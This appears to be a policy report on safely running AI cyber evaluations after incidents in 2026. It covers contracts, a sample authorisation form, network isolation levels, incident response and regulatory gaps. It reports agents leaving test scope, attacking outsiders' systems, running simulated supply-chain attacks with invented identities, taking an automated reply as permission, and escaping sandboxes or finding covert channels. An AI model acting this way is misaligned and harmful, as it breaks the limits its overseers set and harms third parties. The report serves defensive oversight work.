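Anthropic blamed its open internet connection on a misunderstanding with Irregular. A contract can prevent this kind of misunderstanding by naming who does each job. Whoever runs the network should be responsible for isolating it, and the other party should test the isolation before the first run in case it doesn't meet the contract's terms.

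The developer often holds the model's transcripts while the evaluator holds the network records, and an investigator needs both. The two companies should label runs in the same way, synchronise their clocks, and agree how long to keep the logs, who reads them and when. Lowenstein Sandler points out that in both the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, the party that caused the incident held the main evidence and reviewed it only after something else prompted a search.

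Ordinary contracts require the evaluator to notify a client only when something goes wrong in that client's own test. SC Media's commentary on the incidents argues that this is too narrow because many clients may share the same faulty infrastructure. The evaluator should have to notify every client whose runs used a seriously faulty configuration, even if it found the fault during another client's test.

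SC Media also proposes giving clients the right to a retrospective check. If the evaluator discovered a serious fault, it would have to search its old records at a client's request and report which of that client's runs were affected. Suppose an evaluator learns in June that version 14 of its test environment has had an open internet connection since February. If each run's record includes the version number, the evaluator can find the affected runs quickly. If not, staff have to reconstruct months of work from whatever logs remain.

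SC Media recommends a dated record of every run, showing the environment version, the actual network rules, the targets, the model and its safeguards, whether other clients shared the system, and where the evidence is stored. Evaluators would not have to reveal other clients' confidential information. Keeping this record seems a small burden compared with going without one, though a small evaluator may find it hard to store large logs for long.

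The contract should also state who contacts an outside victim, and how quickly. Victims aren't party to the agreement and may not have noticed the break-in. Giving the duty to whichever company discovers the break-in avoids a delay while the companies argue about fault.

### A one-page authorisation for 50 runs

NIST suggests that testers carry a one- or two-page memorandum summarising what they may do. The example below summarises a longer contract for an invented evaluation, in which a developer hires an evaluator to test a model on a simulated office network.

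| Line of the authorisation | Why it is there |
|---|---|
| **Purpose:** Measure whether model version 3.2, with cyber classifiers off, can take over a simulated office network. | A new model version or a change in safeguards needs fresh approval. |
| **Consent:** The evaluator owns the targets. The hosting company agreed to the test in writing on 1 March. | The hosting company's equipment carries the attack, so its consent matters too. |
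| **Time:** 50 runs, ten a day, 8 to 12 March, 09:00 to 17:00, with staff watching. | A run outside these hours is plainly unauthorised, and nobody would be there to stop it. |
| **Targets:** The 20 machines at 10.77.4.10 to 10.77.4.29, named under "harbour.test". | The prompt and the network rules use the same list. |
| **Off limits:** Everything else, including the internet and the scoring server at 10.77.4.5. | Anything not listed is forbidden. The form names the scoring server because agents have attacked scoring systems before. |
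| **Allowed:** Exploiting flaws, guessing passwords and copying planted files on the targets. | Without this line, a cautious agent might refuse the task, and its score would look like inability. |
| **Forbidden:** Contacting people, opening accounts, spending money, publishing anything, altering logs or leaving material for other runs. | Agents did or tried most of these things in 2026. |
| **If stuck:** After two hours without progress, staff may give one of two prepared hints. The agent may stop at any time and keep its partial score. | The agent has less reason to leave the scope. Staff record hints so that the score reflects them. |
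| **Real data:** Stop the run, open and copy nothing more, restrict access to the records and tell the test lead within 15 minutes. | Immediate deletion could destroy evidence that the data's owner needs. |
| **Stop all runs if:** An agent tries to reach anything off limits, a target might be real, or monitoring fails. | The runs share a prompt and a network, so a fault in one may affect the rest. |
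| **Contacts:** The test lead, a deputy, and one person each at the developer and the hosting company, with phone numbers. | Any of them can order a stop. Restarting takes written approval from both signatories. |
| **Names:** Staff check all invented names on 5 March and again each morning. | The ".test" domain needs no check, but invented people, companies and packages do. |
| **Records:** Keep a full record of each run for two years. Answer a request for a retrospective check within five working days. | One of the 2026 faults went unnoticed for about seven months, so 90 days would be too short. |
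| **Signatures:** A senior manager at each company. | Both companies accept the limits, and neither can change them alone. |

The agent needs written instructions on its targets, limits, permitted and forbidden actions, and what to do if it gets stuck. It also needs a working stop command, because it can't act on permission to stop without one.

Before signing the form, the test lead can try it on a colleague who didn't help write it. For example, the test lead could ask whether the agent may log in to an outside email account if it finds the password on a target machine. The form forbids this because the email server isn't on the list of targets. If the colleague has to think hard about a case like this, the wording should be clearer, because the agent will read it 50 times and may not interpret it the same way each time.

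## Isolating a test, monitoring it and responding when it leaves its scope

An agent that misreads its instructions can harm outsiders only if it can reach them. Testers therefore have to decide how much internet access to give it, monitor how it uses that access, and plan how to respond if it leaves the test's scope.

### Four levels of network access

Each step up in network access lets the agent do more of what a real attacker does, and usually exposes more people.

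| Level | What the agent gains | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Closed simulation | An invented network with its own machines and defences | Nobody, unless the isolation fails |
| Stored copy of the web | Search, documentation and saved websites | Nobody by design, though supporting services may lead outside |
| Approved destinations through a monitored gateway | Current software and a few live services | The owners and users of those services |
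| Live internet | Almost everything a real attacker can reach | Anyone online |

A closed simulation can still be a very hard test. AISI ran Zero Energy, its simulation of a hardened company network, without internet access. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 that an infrastructure fault didn't cut short. The agents started on a machine with Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with security tools installed. According to Zorz, they built or repaired other tools as they went.

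In July, AISI gave agents internet access so they could download tools. Zero Energy suggests that installing the tools in advance works just as well, at least for strong models. A weaker model that can't write a missing tool might do worse offline than it would if a real attacker used it.

Zero Energy was also unrealistic because it had no real users, no cloud services for managing logins and no security staff responding to alerts. Internet access wouldn't have supplied the security staff, and designers can imitate the users and cloud services inside the range. AISI's mistake in configuring the router gave the agents a head start and spoiled part of the measurement, but it put no outsider at risk because the range had no internet access.

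The second level is what OpenAI calls an "offline world", a large collection of saved and indexed web pages. Agents can search it, read documentation and practise using applications. Saved pages can't reply to messages, and their contents go out of date. Old pages can still help an evaluator, because a copy made before anyone published a test's answers can't contain them.

A stored copy of the web doesn't cut every connection. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI kept some outside connections for metrics, logging and authentication, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI then had its agents look for weaknesses, and they found ways to get limited internet access through "almost every one of these services".

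Some scientists want stricter separation. InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026) describes an open letter with 499 signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, which calls for disconnection from the internet to be the starting point for any model that can find and exploit software flaws. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) summarises the view of Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, that cutting AI data centres off completely would in effect mean moving the research teams into them, "in Iowa or elsewhere". He also questions whether the safety benefit would justify the burden on a company that did this alone.

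Adler's objection is strongest for training, where thousands of researchers build and change the environments. A cyber test of a hundred runs is much easier to seal off, but outside evaluators of closed models usually have to send requests to the developer's servers, because developers rarely hand over the model itself. They can keep that connection on a separate machine that the agent doesn't control, and leave the practice network with no route out.

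At the third level, a gateway lets the agent reach a short list of approved destinations and records the traffic. The gateway should also limit what the agent can do at those destinations, for example by permitting downloads and blocking posts, uploads and new accounts. Testers might approve a code-sharing site so that the agent can download tools, but AISI's agents used one to approach strangers. A tester who keeps local copies of the necessary software may not need such a site.

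The software developer Simon Willison was surprised that AISI's July agents had no network sandboxing. AISI ran them in virtual machines that isolated them from its other systems, but this did not protect anyone outside the institute.

### Which tests need the live internet

Irregular has argued that controlled internet access is sometimes critical to a realistic test, while OpenAI says that most evaluation does not need live access. These positions are closer than they look, because "controlled" access could mean a short list of approved destinations and "most" allows for exceptions.

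Few, if any, cyber tests seem to need access to every site in the world. Tests against live services, such as a cloud provider's real defences, have the strongest case for an exception, but the tester needs the provider's consent anyway, and once the provider agrees, its systems can go on the approved list. An evaluator could find out how much a closed test misses by running the same model on the same range at two levels of access and comparing the scores.

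A better argument for wider access is that models eventually go online. If developers only test them offline, the models will first go online after release, when far more copies are running. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a staged approach. The company relies most on sandboxing and monitoring during research, when it is least sure how a model will behave. As the model gets more access, first among employees and then among customers, OpenAI puts more weight on the model's own alignment and on other controls, and it requires a safety review before each new stage. This seems a better way to learn about online behaviour than a hacking test with the cyber classifiers off, though it depends on the earlier stages revealing the problems that matter.

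### AISI's supply-chain test inside a simulation

In September 2026, AISI published a test of whether agents would attack outsiders, conducted with no real outsiders present. AISI gave pre-release GPT-6 Astra and two older OpenAI models a security task in a fully simulated environment, which included an imitation internet with developers and open-source projects. The cyber classifiers were off.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack outside the scope of the task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Astra invented identities to deceive the simulated developers and used fake accounts to argue against correct security reviews.

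If each model had the same number of runs, the smallest number that fits both percentages is 48, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. If the runs were independent and the models did not really differ, a gap that large would occur by chance about 0.6 per cent of the time. Sol's three attacks against GPT-5.5's zero would be much weaker evidence of a difference, since a gap of that size would occur by chance about 24 per cent of the time.

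AISI then repeated the test with a clearer prompt that limited the agents to a list of local systems. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target, according to Help Net Security.

Astra was also the only one of the three models that asked for permission, which it often did before attacking. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Testers can avoid this problem by making the automated reply a refusal, so that no request is approved without a person reading it.

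AISI says the main limitation is that the models may have detected signs of a simulation and behaved differently. Such signs are difficult to remove. In April, AISI reported that an open-source agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

The 29.2 per cent rate therefore doesn't measure how often Astra would attack real projects, and AISI says only that the model might attempt it. But the result is a good reason to keep Astra away from the live internet during tests, and the method is suitable for screening each new model before anyone decides on its access. A result with no attacks would be less informative, because AISI based its assessment on what it knew from earlier incidents, and it describes spotting entirely new kinds of failure as an urgent open question.

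### The ten Key Practices

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA (the National Security Agency) and CISA (the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) published voluntary guidance on incidents of this kind. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) covers the training and evaluation of "super intelligence" (SI), the US executive branch's term for AI. NIST's contribution came from CAISSI, the centre formerly called CAISI.

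The agencies define a control incident as an event in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise their operator's explicit or implicit limits, whether or not an outsider is affected. It could be an unauthorised payment, an unauthorised message to a stranger or the misuse of a physical machine, and needn't involve hacking. A near-miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but didn't become one.

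The practices follow the order in which an operator would need them.

**Preparation** has two practices, the first of which is technical. Operators should give agents only the access that the task requires, use each environment once where possible, limit communication between agents and write clear instructions about scope. They should also find and restrict the ways an agent could keep running unobserved, especially anything that would let it copy a model. NIST, NSA and CISA want operators to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in the set-up. They recommend having people and AI systems attack the controls before use, but warn against using AI where an out-of-scope action could harm critical systems.

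Second, staff should agree on how to rate an incident's severity, hold drills, and set up a way for outsiders to report problems. Operators should also bring in independent auditors and evaluators.

**Detection** also has two practices. Operators should define each agent's boundary and watch for activity outside it. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, one suggestion is to plant canaries, markers that an agent would touch only if it had gone somewhere it shouldn't. Operators should also test and secure the monitors themselves.

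**Response** means collecting evidence and shutting down the activity. Operators should preserve the model and its environment as far as the investigation requires. Their shutdown policies should also cover a monitor that fails or is tampered with, because a test that continues without a working monitor looks normal to the people watching it.

**Recovery** is a single practice. Before restarting agents, operators should verify that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work.

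The last three concern **reporting**: coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and informing the public. Operators should meet any legal duty to report and voluntarily send details of control incidents and near-misses to CAISSI and the NSA. Where appropriate, they should also publish details as early as feasible.

### What the practices leave open

Two careful managers could classify the same action differently, because an action has to be "significant" to count as an incident and the agencies list severity scores as future work. Suppose an agent tries to reach a forbidden website and the gateway blocks it. This looks more like a near-miss than a control incident, because the limit held. But a stuck agent might make hundreds of such attempts in an afternoon, and reporting them all would make the important ones hard to find. For now, each operator has to choose its own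 cut-off, which will make it hard to compare the numbers they report.

The word "uninstructed" is also hard to apply. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* interprets the definition as depending on whether the agent itself departed from its mandate. If an attacker plants hidden instructions and the agent follows them, the agencies treat its actions as instructed. By the same logic, if a tester mistypes an address and the agent attacks a stranger's server as ordered, there may be no control incident, even though the harm to the stranger is the same. The event could still be reported as a cybersecurity incident under the older US definition. In AISI's July runs, some agents followed notes that other agents had left for them, and it isn't clear whether an agent counts as an "adversarial source".

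The most serious criticism is that the practices do too little for outsiders who may be harmed. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, and only one of the ten is mainly about affected parties. Because the document is voluntary, it gives victims no right to an early warning, evidence or help with the clean-up. The reporting channel for outsiders is useful, but only to those who have noticed the break-in and know whose agent it was. In the 2026 incidents, some victims had not noticed the break-ins.

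In its readiness checklist, SANS, a security training organisation, asks companies whether their response plans cover a break-in by a vendor's internal test, including who to call, what to request and what they would owe their customers. This is sensible advice for an AI developer's customers, but it won't help much if the victim is a volunteer who maintains free software, or a small firm whose name happens to match one invented for a test.

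### What AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic changed

All three organisations paused some of their work after the incidents, and all three have since restarted at least part of it.

| Organisation | Network access | Monitoring | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Staff must justify internet access for each test | Live monitoring that can flag or block actions | Checks that agents can solve the task as intended |
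| OpenAI | No live internet in frontier training | Covers all internal uses with tools | Continuous attacks on its own containment by its strongest models |
| Anthropic | Technical checks that test environments are isolated | Automated monitoring | Explicit limits in the instructions |

AISI committed to the changes in its August incident report. On 1 October it announced that it had made them with help from the National Cyber Security Centre and could resume most evaluation. It had already been using detailed network controls in all its evaluations except the cyber ranges. Three weeks before the July incident, it had published an exercise in which AI models searched its research platform for misconfigurations. Such a search would probably not have prevented the incident, because the open internet connection was deliberate.

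Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on the test environment as its only layer of containment, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. It now wants several independent controls. Anthropic also began limiting its newest models' access to the live internet about two weeks before OpenAI announced its own policy on 23 October, InfoCom reports.

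OpenAI has published the most about its changes. It restricts what a model can do inside a sandbox, puts the sandbox in a virtual machine, and cuts the whole cluster of computers off from the internet. After a model used a misconfiguration to get out of its offline environment, OpenAI paused frontier training on 20 September and restarted it on 1 October. During the pause, it used its most cyber-capable models to look for further weaknesses.

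ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes OpenAI's summary of the search. The agents found previously unknown flaws, ways out of virtual machines and a way for separated agents to communicate through shared hardware. They found no route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding it from OpenAI's monitors. They may still have found routes that were hard to use or that the monitors would detect. Containment therefore depends partly on monitoring, which is fine as long as somebody responds in time.

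Using capable agents to test containment is itself hazardous. OpenAI reports that the agents got limited internet access. The US agencies' warning about critical systems therefore applies to OpenAI's method. The safest version would have the agents attack a copy of the research environment, with further barriers around it.

NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, announced several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system on 22 October, three weeks after training restarted. If those vulnerabilities already existed on 1 October, OpenAI restarted without knowing about them. That wouldn't prove the restart was reckless, since a system this large will probably always have some undiscovered flaws, but it does show why outsiders should look for flaws even after a company has done its own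 search.

OpenAI's monitoring depends partly on monitorability, its term for how reliably a monitor can spot unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its plan to cheat is easier to catch than one that doesn't. Astra sometimes attacked without writing any reasoning, so monitors also need to watch network traffic and commands, which can show that an agent contacted a forbidden address even if its reasons are unknown.

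### What 300 clean runs can show

Suppose a team has completed 300 runs with no out-of-scope action and wants to widen its agents' access. To find the highest plausible rate p of such actions, it can ask which rate would produce 300 clean runs only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The 95 per cent upper bound on the rate of runs with out-of-scope actions is about 1 per cent. Even a rate that low would mean about 1,400 such runs across the 141,006 that Anthropic's July review covered.

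The true rate may be far below this bound. At the rate of break-ins in Anthropic's review, about one run in 23,500, a team would have about a 99 per cent chance of seeing 300 clean runs in a row. The team therefore can't tell from a clean record whether its test will never hurt anyone or will eventually break into several companies.

To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is no higher than one in 23,500, the team would need about 70,000 clean runs. The same confidence in a rate no higher than one in 141,006 would require about 422,000. No evaluator is likely to do that many runs for a single configuration, and a new model, prompt or tool would make much of the evidence out of date.

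If the true rate were 8 per cent, as in AISI's July exercise, 300 clean runs in a row would be practically impossible. The team can therefore conclude that its set-up has no common fault, provided that its monitoring would have caught such a fault and that the runs were independent.

The result also applies only to the level of access the agent had during the test. For example, 300 runs in which an agent had no way to contact strangers don't show that it would leave them alone if it could contact them.

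A clean record is a reason to continue testing at the same level of access, but only weak evidence for granting more. The case for more access has to rest mainly on what happens when an agent misbehaves. Suppose the true rate is 1 per cent, so that 1,400 runs go out of scope. If a gateway stops 99 per cent of these before they reach anyone, 14 remain. If live monitoring then stops nine-tenths of those, one or two remain. This estimate holds only if the gateway and the monitoring fail for different reasons. If both run on the same machine, a single fault could let all 1,400 through.

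When a test needs more access, the team can add one destination for a limited time to answer one question, then remove it. OpenAI plans to keep its tests offline until better safeguards justify broader access, but Engadget points out that the company hasn't said what those improvements would be. Outsiders could more easily check a condition written in advance, and a team under deadline pressure would have more trouble reinterpreting it.

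### When an agent leaves its scope

Imagine the invented 50-run test of an office network is on its third day. At 10:20, an alert shows run 23 copying a staff list from a machine that isn't among the targets. The hosting company says the machine belongs to another customer, a dental practice.

1. **Stop.** The person watching ends all the runs, because they share a network, and doesn't wait to be certain. Staff cut the connection from outside the agent's machine, so that stopping doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. They then look for anything that could continue without it, such as accounts, uploaded files, running programs or notes for other agents. In July, AISI also disabled internal access to its most capable models. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told The Indian Express that the institute had caught the behaviour and "stopped it quickly". This is true if we count from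 the alert, but the agents had been out of scope for three days by then.

2. **Preserve evidence.** Staff copy the machines' contents before rebuilding anything, and save the model version, prompts, transcripts, network settings and traffic records. NIST, NSA and CISA list evidence before shutdown, but if the two conflict while the agent is still inside someone's system, stopping it should come first. The staff list is evidence as well as other people's personal data, so the team restricts access to it and reads no more than it must.

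3. **Tell those affected.** Someone phones the dental practice that morning and explains which machine the agent entered, when, what it copied and what it may have left behind. The practice may have its own duty to inform its staff, so the team shouldn't wait until it understands the cause. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what its agents had left and to notify the users they had contacted. The job can become very large. NDTV reports that OpenAI informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

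4. **Notify the authorities.** The evaluator and the developer check which reports the law requires of each of them and who will send them. In the United States, they can also send the details to CAISSI and the NSA. An early report can say plainly what the team doesn't yet know.

5. **Review past runs.** The team searches the 22 earlier runs, and every other test that used the same network settings, for traffic to any address outside the permitted list. Searching for the technical fault is more reliable than looking for transcripts that sound alarming. AISI combined automated scans with expert reading, and also began auditing older evaluations. In this example, the search finds that runs 9 and 16 had probed the dental practice's machine without getting in. The practice needs to know about those attempts too, and any other client whose tests used the faulty settings needs a warning.

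6. **Resume.** The team fixes the cause, then has someone who didn't make the repair try to reach the dental practice's machine from the agent's position. It triggers the monitor and the shutdown mechanism on purpose to see that they work. Senior managers at both companies sign a new authorisation, and the first few runs go one at a time. If nobody can explain how run 23 reached the machine, the team doesn't know what to fix, and the test stays off.

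## What standards bodies and governments have set, and what is missing

Official guidance on testing AI models is largely voluntary, and much of it is still in draft. It also deals far more with measuring a model well than with protecting outsiders during the test, although the US agencies' Key Practices are an exception.

### Where each instrument stands

| Instrument | Status | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
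| NIST AI 800-1, on misuse of AI models | Second draft, January 2025 | Voluntary |
| NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmarks | Draft, comments closed March 2026 | Voluntary |
| NIST IR 8621, on managing AI incidents | Published report of a workshop | None, as it describes plans |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Signed June 2026, test framework finished by August | Directs agencies, but developers can decline |
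| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Applies since August 2025 | Binding on developers of the most capable general models |
| Safety and Security chapter of the EU's general-purpose AI code | Published July 2025 | A voluntary way to show compliance with the Act |
| ISO/IEC 42119 series, on testing AI systems | Developed in parts, including work on red teaming | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it |
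| AISI's work on technical best practice | Announced October 2026 | None |

AI 800-1 covers uplift in the most detail, but its future is unclear. The consultation on its second draft closed in March 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* listed no final version at the end of that year. NIST had based the draft partly on an executive order that President Trump revoked five days after the consultation opened.

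AI 800-2 is narrower. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) describes its aims as valid, transparent and reproducible results.

Governments have also tried to agree on good practice internationally through NAAIMES, a network of AI institutes. Its best-practice document (NAAIMES, 2026) came out in July, the month of the AISI and Hugging Face incidents. The document doesn't cover how to build a test, how to interpret the results, agent tests, or attempts to get past a model's safeguards. For agent tests, including how to configure the sandbox, it refers readers to a METR protocol, AI 800-2 and academic work. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers had already offered NIST their findings on how reliably agents perform.

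AISI announced its own programme on 12 October, ten weeks after it disclosed its incident. It set out the technical practices it thinks frontier developers need most urgently, and how it will work with industry to develop them. In May, the UK government had agreed with Australia to work on international best practice for testing, but neither announcement creates a duty for anyone running a test.

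The next table compares the three sets of provisions that deal most directly with evaluation. It omits the US voluntary tests because their benchmark is classified, and IR 8621 and AISI's programme because they mainly describe future work.

| Subject | AI 800-1 draft | AI 800-2 draft | EU Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario choice | Name the attacker, the tasks, the model's role and the harm | Choose a suitable benchmark | Develop scenarios for serious risks, including cyberattacks |
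| Uplift comparison | Compare with tools attackers already have | None, as automated tests have no human participants | Lists human uplift studies as one possible method |
| Reporting of results | Enough detail to reproduce each test | Transparent, reproducible results | A report to the EU's AI Office |
| Authorised scope | A clearly defined task for red teams | Outside its stated aims | No specific rule for a test's targets |
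| Isolation | A general aim of avoiding harm from measurement | NAAIMES refers evaluators to it for sandboxes | Security measures aimed mainly at theft or escape of the model |
| Evaluator competence | Expertise, independence and no conflicting incentives | Outside its stated aims | Qualified teams, and outside evaluators with some exceptions |
| Incident reporting | Misuse by people | Outside its stated aims | Serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days |

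Authorised scope has the emptiest row in the table, even though penetration testers have had written rules on it for decades. AI evaluators could adapt those rules, but none of these documents includes an instruction to do so.

### AI 800-1 and the measurement of uplift

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) starts from a "threat profile", which describes an attacker, the tasks needed to cause harm, what the model adds to each task, and the resulting harm. The same ability can appear in several profiles, since a criminal gang and a state might both use a model to find software flaws, but for different purposes. Developers then estimate marginal risk, which is the risk the model adds beyond what attackers can already do with existing tools.

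The cyber appendix describes three ways a model could add risk. Automation lets attackers do more with the same resources. Attainment makes their attacks more likely to succeed, for instance by giving them better techniques. Accessibility lets new people carry out an attack. Google DeepMind's distinction between throughput and capability uplift covers automation and accessibility, but doesn't obviously cover an established gang whose usual attacks start working more often.

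NIST also wants evaluators to consider how many attempts the attacker gets. A model that succeeds in 5 per cent of attempts has about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 60, if the attempts are independent (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95). It could give high uplift to someone practising on a private copy of the target, but almost none to someone attacking a closely monitored network, where the first failure might end the attack.

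Testing can start with cheap automated tasks, which may be enough to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If the results are inconclusive or suggest a risk, developers should move to more expensive and precise tests. They should also try to get the model's best performance, and allow for the possibility that a real attacker would try harder than they did.

The draft is much less useful for the problem that emerged in 2026, when agents attacked strangers' computers during authorised tests. It defines misuse as deliberate and excludes accidental harms to public safety, so such attacks would usually fall outside it. NIST recognises that imitating attackers realistically can be too dangerous or unethical, and wants developers to avoid causing harm when they measure dangerous abilities. But the draft's seven objectives include no method for isolating a cyber test. An evaluator who followed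 its advice on maximum performance and realism without adding protections could recreate the conditions that led to AISI's incident.

Industry had a different complaint about the first draft, in 2024. SIIA, a trade association for software and information companies, wanted NIST to label practices "aspirational" where it couldn't provide technical guidance on how to carry them out. The request was fair, because there is still no agreed way to carry out an instruction such as "assess marginal risk". The second draft partly addresses the complaint. NIST says it added an appendix on existing approaches to measurement, and it acknowledges in its introduction to the subject that the methods are immature.

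### The EU's binding duties

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones, to evaluate them using standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing. Developers must also assess and reduce serious risks, secure the models, and report serious incidents without undue delay.

A developer that signs the code of practice agrees to work out how serious risks could come about, test for them, and give the AI Office a report before release. Independent outside evaluators must take part unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

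Signatories also agree to file a first incident report within two days if the model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harms.

These rules fit the 2026 incidents badly. The Act defines a serious incident by the harm that results, so a failed attempt may not count. AISI, for example, found no real-world harm from its July runs. The duties also fall on the model's developer, so a contractor or government institute that runs the test has no direct duty under Article 55. And the Act generally exempts research and testing before release, unless the testing is in real-world conditions. Its definition of real-world testing describes deliberate tests by a developer, which doesn't clearly include an agent getting out by accident. The European Commission has interpreted the duties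 for the most capable models as covering a model's whole life, starting with training, so the exemption may protect their developers less than it seems.

California's SB 53 has a similar gap. It requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Breaking into a small company's database would probably not qualify as a loss of control. A separate category covers some models that deceive their developers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), an overview of twelve companies' published safety policies, refers to both SB 53 and the EU code.

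### The US voluntary tests

The United States chose to make government testing of AI models' hacking abilities voluntary for developers. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reports that the White House finished the testing framework by its August deadline, after President Trump signed the order on 2 June.

The order sets up a classified benchmark of advanced cyber abilities. A model that reaches a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government asks its developer for up to 30 days of access before any "trusted partners" get it. These partners include companies that run critical infrastructure, which could use the model to find weaknesses in their own systems.

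Thirty days is enough for many agent runs, but not for a trial with people. RAND's trial took about four months. The US tests are therefore likely to produce evidence of what a model can do alone, and officials will still have to infer how much it would help a particular kind of attacker.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order because the director of the National Security Agency both helps set the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. There are also no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The article proposes that NIST write some, and that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. These centres have secure buildings and suitable staff, and don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies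 would still make the final decision.

This would help with technical errors, but the centres would be more independent of developers than of the government. The Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, would choose them and already pays for much of their work. An assessor from another part of government, or a second assessor working for Congress, would be a stronger check.

Keeping the test tasks secret keeps the answers out of training data and away from criminals, but the government could do this and still publish the number of attempts, the token limits and the uncertainty in the results. NIST is already trying a version of this in another field. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes tests that use data models haven't seen and initially cover models that handle both images and text.

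### Plans for incidents

NIST IR 8621 reports on a workshop held on 14 May 2026, two months before the AISI and Hugging Face incidents. According to ExecutiveGov, its more than 400 participants discussed how ordinary incident response could fail when AI is involved. Disconnecting one computer may not stop an agent that has access to other services, so staff also need to cancel its credentials. Investigators may be unable to reproduce what happened, because the same model can act differently the next time. A vendor may hold the records investigators need, so participants wanted contracts to include audit rights, notification duties and promises to preserve evidence.

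The next step is to revise SP 800-61, the incident-response guide last updated in April 2025 (NIST, 2025). *AI Incident Management*, NIST's slides from the workshop, separated attacks on AI from harm caused by AI. MeriTalk reports that the revised guide may be divided the same way, with Part A covering cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and a possible Part B covering misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. Part B would be the natural place for general advice on agents that act outside their scope. NIST has set no deadlines for any of this work.

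The workshop also exposed a conflict between collecting evidence and protecting privacy. Investigators want prompts, outputs and records of tool use, which may contain other people's private data. If an agent copies a customer database into its transcript, anyone who can read the transcript can also read the customers' data. Any standard on keeping records therefore has to limit who can read them and how long evaluators keep them.

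ExecutiveGov also reports that Senator Edward Markey has proposed a five-member federal board to investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging AI risks. The board would have no regulatory role. It could help when the company that caused an incident holds most of the evidence, if it could make the company hand that evidence over.

### A common record for scenarios and results

NIST's AI 800-1 draft encourages developers to share threat profiles and build a joint knowledge base, and researchers at RAND have called for standard benchmarks of uplift. We infer from the gaps in current reporting that every published result should come with one short record combining the two.

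The record would state the assumed attacker, what the comparison group could use, the time or token limit, which safeguards were on, and how many people or runs started and how many finished. It would also state whether anyone had checked the successes for cheating, because AISI has reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

Such a record would have included details missing from published tests, such as how many attempts Irregular averaged for its Astra result. An evaluator could fill in these fields in perhaps an hour, because the team needs the information anyway.

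Standard tasks would be harder to maintain than a standard record, because they would go out of date much faster than the record's fields. The best score on The Last Ones rose from no completed runs to seven in ten within months. If a committee took three years to approve a task, every model would be able to do it by then.

A more serious objection is that a team can fill in every field of the record and still have run a bad study. The record would make at least some of the faults visible. If a company announced "no significant uplift" from a trial with 15 people in each group, readers could see from the group size that the trial had little chance of detecting anything but a huge effect.

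### Proof of isolation

Several organisations now check their containment before starting or restarting work, as the Key Practices recommend. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. But OpenAI's own committees oversee the resulting decisions. This report suggests requiring evaluators to show someone outside the team evidence of isolation before a high-risk run.

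The evidence could be a dated, written record of the connection checks that careful teams already run from the agent's machine, with the configuration version. For stronger models, the evaluator could also test whether the agent can break out of its sandbox. AISI published a benchmark for this, SandboxEscapeBench, in March 2026.

Requiring proof of isolation would very probably have caught the open connection in Irregular's tests. It might have missed the unknown flaw that OpenAI's agents exploited in July, because nobody can check for a flaw they don't know exists. AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose, so a check would only have confirmed the access unless the standard also required AISI to justify it. Proof of isolation is therefore an easy way to guard against one common mistake, but evaluators would still need to monitor their tests.

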